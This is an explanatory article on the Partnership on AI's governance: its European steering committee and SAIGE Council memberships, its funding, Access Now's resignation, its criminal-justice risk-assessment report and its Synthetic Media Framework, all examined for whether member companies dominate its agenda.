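The Partnership on AI announced its first regional committee in December 2025. Twenty-five of PAI's roughly 140 partners had headquarters in the European Union or the United Kingdom. The table sorts the 18 members by type of employer, and a dash means PAI's lists do not give the person's job.

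| Member | Employer | Job |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | | |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Google DeepMind | – |
| Jasmien César | Mastercard | Vice-president and senior counsel for privacy, AI and data |
| Malte Firlus | Amazon | – |
| Burce Gültekin | Ingka Group (IKEA) | Chief data and analytics officer, IKEA Retail |
| Olga Nowicka | OpenAI | EU policy and partnerships lead |
| John Tass-Parker | JPMorganChase | – |
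| Peter Van Dyck | A&O Shearman | Head of the Belgian technology and data practice |
| **Nonprofits and think tanks** | | |
| Mark Brakel | Future of Life Institute | Global director of policy |
| Gemma Galdon Clavell | Eticas AI | – |
| Linda Griffin | Mozilla | – |
| Alex Krasodomski | Chatham House | – |
| Gaia Marcus | Ada Lovelace Institute | Director |
| Nicolas Moes | The Future Society | Executive director |
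| Andrea Renda | Centre for European Policy Studies | Director of research |
| Roxana Rugina | Impact AI | – |
| **Media** | | |
| Kate Saunders | BBC | – |
| **Academic** | | |
| Maarten de Rijke | Innovation Centre for Artificial Intelligence | – |
| Claudia Roda | American University of Paris | Professor of computer science |

Seven of the 18 members work for companies. Two others work for Mozilla and Eticas AI, which are hard to classify because PAI's partner list names a related foundation for each. Counting them as companies brings the total to nine, half the committee. Either way, companies have a much larger share of the committee than of PAI's membership, where they make up less than a fifth. Only two members, Barnhart and Firlus, come from founding companies.

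All the employers except the Centre for European Policy Studies and the American University of Paris are partners or have a related foundation that is one. Employers don't have to be headquartered in Europe either, since Mastercard, Amazon, OpenAI, JPMorganChase and Mozilla are American.

Among the company members whose jobs PAI has published, most work in policy, law or data management. The company representatives PAI named in 2017 were scientists and technical leaders. Both groups are small, but the change makes sense for a committee that deals with regulation.

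PAI asked the committee to advise on its strategy, programs and partnerships in Europe. It gave it four subjects:

- how the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is put into effect and fits with rules elsewhere;
- auditing, risk assessment and disclosure to investors;
- new abilities of generative AI and of AI agents, including a PAI framework for monitoring agents;
- how people interact with AI, including chatbots that act as companions.

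Partnership on AI's *European Steering Committee* adds that the members meet "regularly" and can recommend actions. In mid-2026 the page still described the committee as "in formation" and listed the same 18 members.

Giving advice can still benefit the adviser. Van Dyck welcomed "a seat at the table where global AI norms are shaped" and said it would help A&O Shearman advise clients on complying with rules in different countries.

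### The Partner Council and the SAIGE Council

The Partnership on AI (PAI) does not mention a Partner Council on its public governance page or in its annual report for 2025. Its steering committees and the SAIGE Council, a group of individual experts, advise it. The "Expert Council" listed in PAI's website menu is probably the SAIGE Council.

The Partnership on AI launched the SAIGE Council in October 2025 as a standing advisory body. It had tested the idea that May in Chicago, where 22 experts discussed neglected areas of AI research and commented on the council's proposed structure. The council has 13 members:

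- Seven work at universities: Erik Brynjolfsson (Stanford), Molly Crockett (Princeton), Costa Samaras (Carnegie Mellon), David Danks (University of California, San Diego), Serge Belongie (Copenhagen), Gina Neff (Cambridge and Queen Mary University of London) and Simon Chesterman (National University of Singapore).
- The other six came from elsewhere: Sasha Luccioni (Hugging Face), Chinasa T. Okolo (Technēculturǎ), Joaquin Quiñonero Candela (OpenAI), Abigail Sellen (Microsoft), Kofi Yeboah (Mozilla Foundation) and Rafael Zanatta (Data Privacy Brasil).

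The SAIGE Council's members advise on AI agents, human-AI interaction, the environment, democracy and labor. Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council* describes regular meetings about PAI's new strategic plan, which should eventually lead to a "Public Roadmap" that the council helps to write. Members can identify research needs and recommend actions, but PAI has not given them the power to approve or block anything.

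PAI calls the members independent. They can evidently have ties to industry, since Sellen works for Microsoft, so "independent" seems to mean that they speak for themselves. Quiñonero Candela is the best evidence for this. His earlier seat on PAI's board belonged to Facebook, but he joined the SAIGE Council while at OpenAI, and in July 2026 PAI still listed him as a member, with "Ex-OpenAI" beside his name.

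The council is less independent of PAI's management. Finlay, the chief executive, chairs this group of experts, who advise her organization.

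## How far partners shape the agenda

Partners might influence which topics PAI takes up or how it words its guidance, even without formal power over its work, and PAI might persuade partners to change their own practices. Each kind of influence needs its own evidence because one can occur without the others. For example, a company could strongly influence the choice of topics without ever editing a report, and a report could have no effect on what companies do even if nonprofits wrote half of it.

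In 2017, Xconomy asked how much influence nonprofit partners would have on issues that could conflict with the companies' business interests. Those issues are still the best test of the nonprofits' influence.

### How PAI chooses its topics

Partnership on AI's *Our Approach* gives four criteria for starting a workstream, meaning a continuing line of work:

- PAI and its partners have room to act, and PAI can get the skills, experts and data it needs.
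- The issue needs PAI's public voice as a nonprofit with many kinds of members.
- The work fits with PAI's other projects.
- It extends PAI's international reach. Partners are committed to it, "e.g. funding, engagement", and might adopt the recommendations.

PAI has separate criteria for calling a meeting. The topic must need a range of perspectives, people must disagree about it in ways that discussion might help, and technology companies' researchers must have something to contribute.

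A topic that no technology company wants to discuss would do badly on both lists, because companies have much of the relevant data and are the partners best placed to adopt recommendations about AI products. Their refusal to take part could therefore work much like a veto. Nonprofits have some of the same leverage, since a topic that interested only companies would fail the test of diverse perspectives, but they are less likely to have the data or the products.

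PAI does not appear to have published a list of topics it turned down, so outsiders can't tell how often it rejected one because companies weren't interested.

### Money as a source of influence

PAI's tax return for 2024 shows revenue of about $9.0 million, including $8.4 million in contributions and grants, and spending of $8.4 million. According to its annual report for 2025, 53 percent of revenue came from corporations and 47 percent from philanthropy. If the split was similar in 2024, companies gave about $4.8 million that year, an average of roughly $180,000 for each of PAI's 26 or so industry partners, though the founders may well give more than the rest.

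The Partnership on AI (PAI) always treats "primary corporate funding" as general operating support. Legally, the money is a charitable contribution that is not reserved for a project and does not buy goods or services. PAI presents this as a safeguard against undue influence on its agenda and programs. It repeated the point in the *Funding Disclosure* note to one of its studies, where it also acknowledged that Apple funded it and had an employee on its board.

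The rule stops a company from using its main contribution to commission a report on a subject of its choice, but the word "primary" allows other corporate support, such as Salesforce's backing of PAI's enterprise workshops.

Foundations can have a more direct say than companies. The Partnership on AI (PAI)'s *Our Funding* describes project funds, for which funders work with PAI on a specific project with agreed outputs. Not every foundation uses them. MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists $3.3 million in grants from 2017 to 2025, all but $5,000 of it for general operations. PAI has also received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a coalition of funders that includes the Ford Foundation, a PAI partner.

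PAI's rule that a company's main contribution can't be tied to a project is hard to reconcile with its criterion that partners show commitment to a workstream, for example by funding it. For the criterion, PAI may have had in mind funding from foundations, or extra corporate support like Salesforce's.

The rule also cannot prevent a company from giving less the next year, and staff who know this may avoid topics the company would dislike without being asked to. No company is known to have threatened to cut its funding, and PAI has some protection if one did. It had net assets of $7.2 million at the end of 2024, enough for about ten months of spending if donors had put no restrictions on the money. But it spent $1.5 million more than it took in during 2023, so losing several large contributors would soon strain its finances.

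Nonprofit partners have no such payment to withhold, but if they leave, PAI loses some of its credibility as more than an industry group.

### Access Now's resignation

The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a partner. When it joined, it argued that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow. It hoped to use PAI to press for enforcement and accountability.

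In its resignation letter, Access Now thanked PAI for useful conversations and explained why it was leaving. Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, responded in an interview with VentureBeat (2020). The table lists the complaints alongside the replies.

| Access Now's complaint | Lyons's reply |
|---|---|
| Civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI. | No direct reply in the published interview. |
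| PAI had not changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. | Changing industry practice takes time. PAI had run programs for only two years, and companies had already made some small changes. |
| Members' views differed so radically that PAI's publications were of little use to a group that wanted human rights impact assessments and "red lines". | It is hard to reach consensus among diverse groups, and PAI can't rush it. |
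| PAI's work could not be brought into line with Access Now's positions, including a ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools for mass surveillance. | PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact, and it isn't always in the best position to take a stance. |

Lyons had little evidence on the second complaint. Her main example was that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest, overseen by PAI, to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). Joining a research contest contributes to the field but doesn't require a company to change its products. Lyons also said that PAI's work on fairness had influenced how some companies handled the issue internally, but she declined to name them, so outsiders couldn't check her claim.

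Facial recognition divided the partners. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology. PAI published an educational resource and took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. In an organization that looks for consensus, determined opposition from either side can be enough to prevent a position, so no partner had to dictate this outcome. Having no position suits the sellers better than the people who want a ban. Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to US police in June 2020, but this was during that month's mass protests, and Lyons did not credit PAI with the decision.

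VentureBeat also reported, citing Lyons, that PAI had neither produced research nor formed a steering committee on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. Few subjects are closer to the founders' interests. This doesn't prove that the founders kept PAI away from it, since a young organization won't have studied most subjects, and PAI had just started its initiative on sharing AI's economic gains.

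Access Now was also likely to be disappointed, because it wanted bans and had joined an organization that included the companies it wanted to restrict. Its letter is good evidence that PAI was poorly suited to securing bans, but weaker evidence that nonprofits with more modest goals had no influence.

### Who shaped the criminal-justice report

PAI's first research report, published in April 2019, is an example of how partners affect a text. It concerned risk-assessment tools, statistical models that predict, for instance, whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. California had passed a law, Senate Bill 10, to replace cash bail with a system that relied on these tools. In November 2018, PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the state's Judicial Council on the law.

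In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame describes objecting to the draft that December with three colleagues. Ochigame was then a graduate student researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI partner. The group's research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, whereas PAI had drafted minimum requirements for using them responsibly. They feared the statement would make the tools look acceptable once the data was fixed. One colleague wrote in an email, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI."

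That was an exaggeration, because the staff did respond to the criticism. They added that many experts believed courts could never justly detain people on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and argued that the companies had little to lose from it, since none of PAI's major firms sold pretrial tools. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained privately that PAI would "water down stuff we try to say". Ochigame and the others urged Ito to leave PAI, but the lab stayed.

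Ochigame was a party to the dispute and had volunteered with a prison-abolition group that campaigned against the tools. Still, the article quotes messages written at the time, so it is stronger evidence than memory alone. PAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

The published report was harsher than Ochigame's account of the draft would suggest. PAI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* set out ten requirements that existing tools largely failed to meet. It also urged lawmakers to compare the tools with other possible reforms, not just with human judges. That is a much tougher standard, because a tool could be fairer than a biased judge and still be worse than an alternative such as helping defendants get to court.

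PAI's staff wrote the report with many of the partners, with particularly extensive input from the working group on fairness. About 30 to 40 of the more than 80 partners suggested or wrote parts of the text. An overwhelming majority of the experts PAI consulted agreed that the tools available then weren't ready for use in detaining anyone without an individual hearing, but they did not agree on whether better tools ever could be. Peter Eckersley, who worked on the report at PAI, likewise said there was consensus on the requirements but not on whether using such systems would ever be appropriate.

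PAI identified only some of the partners on one side of this disagreement. It noted that many of its civil-society partners had taken a public stand, and cited comments on the California rules from a group that included two partners, Upturn and the AI Now Institute. VentureBeat described the other side, without naming any organizations, as members who thought algorithms could do better than biased judges. Alice Xiang, a PAI researcher, declined to tell the publication which organizations had contributed directly.

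PAI warned readers not to treat the report as the view of any particular member. It was meant to convey "the widely held views of the artificial intelligence research community as a whole", which is a broad claim for a report based on consultations with members and outside experts. InsideSources, however, presented the findings as the opinion of "Big Tech". VentureBeat wrote in 2020 that PAI opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, although PAI had conceded that the tools might reasonably help to release more people automatically.

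Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the widely used Public Safety Assessment tool, agreed with PAI's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). This gives some support to the Media Lab group's fear that a list of requirements would help legitimize the tools. The list works much like a ban if no tool can meet the requirements, but if some can, it is a guide to getting them accepted. Xiang said in 2019 that no available tool met the requirements.

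Academic and nonprofit partners therefore influenced PAI's wording, and probably how severe the report was, but they did not persuade PAI to reject the tools in principle.

### The Synthetic Media Framework

Staff might accept many comments on a document without any company changing its behavior. The Synthetic Media Framework is a better test of whether companies change what they do, because organizations endorsed it by name and agreed to report how they used it.

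PAI published the framework in February 2023. It makes recommendations to people who build tools for synthetic media and to those who create or distribute it. Most of the advice is about consent and disclosure. Disclosure can be direct, such as a label that viewers see, or indirect, such as information embedded in the file.

PAI worked on its synthetic media framework for a year with more than 50 organizations, according to MediaPost's *Meta, Microsoft Join AI Media Standards Group*. *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) credits feedback from more than 100 stakeholders but names neither them nor the people who drafted the text. PAI's staff probably drafted it. PAI also planned to let its steering committee on AI and media call for a review at any time, a more specific power than it has announced for its newer committees.

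Some of the wording suits toolmakers. PAI asks them to make synthetic media as detectable as possible "without stifling innovation in photorealism", and to make "best efforts" to build in indirect disclosure. A company may have asked for these phrases, or staff may have chosen them to win support, but there's no way to tell without the earlier drafts and comments.

Ten organizations backed the framework at its launch, according to the Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*. Five of them (Adobe, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, OpenAI and WITNESS) are on PAI's 2025 list of partners, but TikTok, the dating company Bumble and the synthetic media startups Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher are not. Google, Meta and Microsoft signed up later, PAI announced. Eighteen organizations eventually backed the framework, and 11 of them are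 on the 2025 list.

Supporters agreed to join a community of practice and to contribute a case example or analysis every year. PAI does not audit or certify them. *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* describes the framework as "a constitution, not a set of laws".

The case studies came out in three rounds. Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) covers the first 11, one from each launch supporter and one by PAI itself. Five more followed later that year, and in 2025 PAI published what it called the final round, from Google, Meedan and Code for Africa. Each of the 18 supporters therefore has one published case study. The launch group had agreed in early 2023 to contribute every year, so even this light commitment seems to have been relaxed in practice, unless supporters sent PAI other examples that it didn't publish.

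Supporters wrote the case studies about their own work, and PAI did not audit the results. One example is PAI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*. In another, Truepic, a company that authenticates images, described a project with Microsoft that documented more than 500 attacks in Ukraine for use by prosecutors. Both describe practical uses of disclosure, which go further than signing a list of principles.

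It's also hard to tell what the framework caused. A company that was already planning to label AI-generated images could endorse the framework, add the labels and write a case study without changing its plans. Better evidence would be confirmation from an outsider that a company dropped or redesigned a product because of a recommendation. In its report for 2024, the Partnership on AI wrote that it had "fostered changes in industry practice" and pointed to the case studies. In the same report, Lama Ahmad, a program manager at OpenAI, praised the framework as useful for working on problems collectively but did not mention any changes OpenAI had made.

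The case studies had a clearer effect on PAI's own work. PAI based policy recommendations on the five case studies about direct disclosure, and in 2025 its *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* drew lessons from all 18 supporters. Supporters helped decide what PAI would learn from by choosing which of their experiences to write about.

### Do companies dominate?

PAI promises that partners will "never individually dictate" its decisions, and none of these cases contradicts that. No company is known to have ordered a change to a report or blocked one. But the critics' complaint is about companies as a group, which the promise doesn't cover. PAI could keep its promise and still avoid whatever most of its corporate funders dislike.

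The case that companies dominate PAI is strongest where PAI has taken no position, above all on facial recognition, and weaker when based on the text of its guidance. The criminal-justice report was severe, but that was easier if Ochigame was right that the major companies didn't sell the kind of product it criticized. A similarly harsh report on something several founders sell would be much better evidence of PAI's independence.

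Partners' influence is also harder to judge without knowing what each of them asked for. In 2020, VentureBeat observed that PAI publishes its members' names but rarely discloses which of them contributed to the policy papers its staff write. PAI did name the organizations behind its 2025 case studies, but they were describing their own work, and it is much easier to be named publicly for that than for asking to soften someone else's draft.
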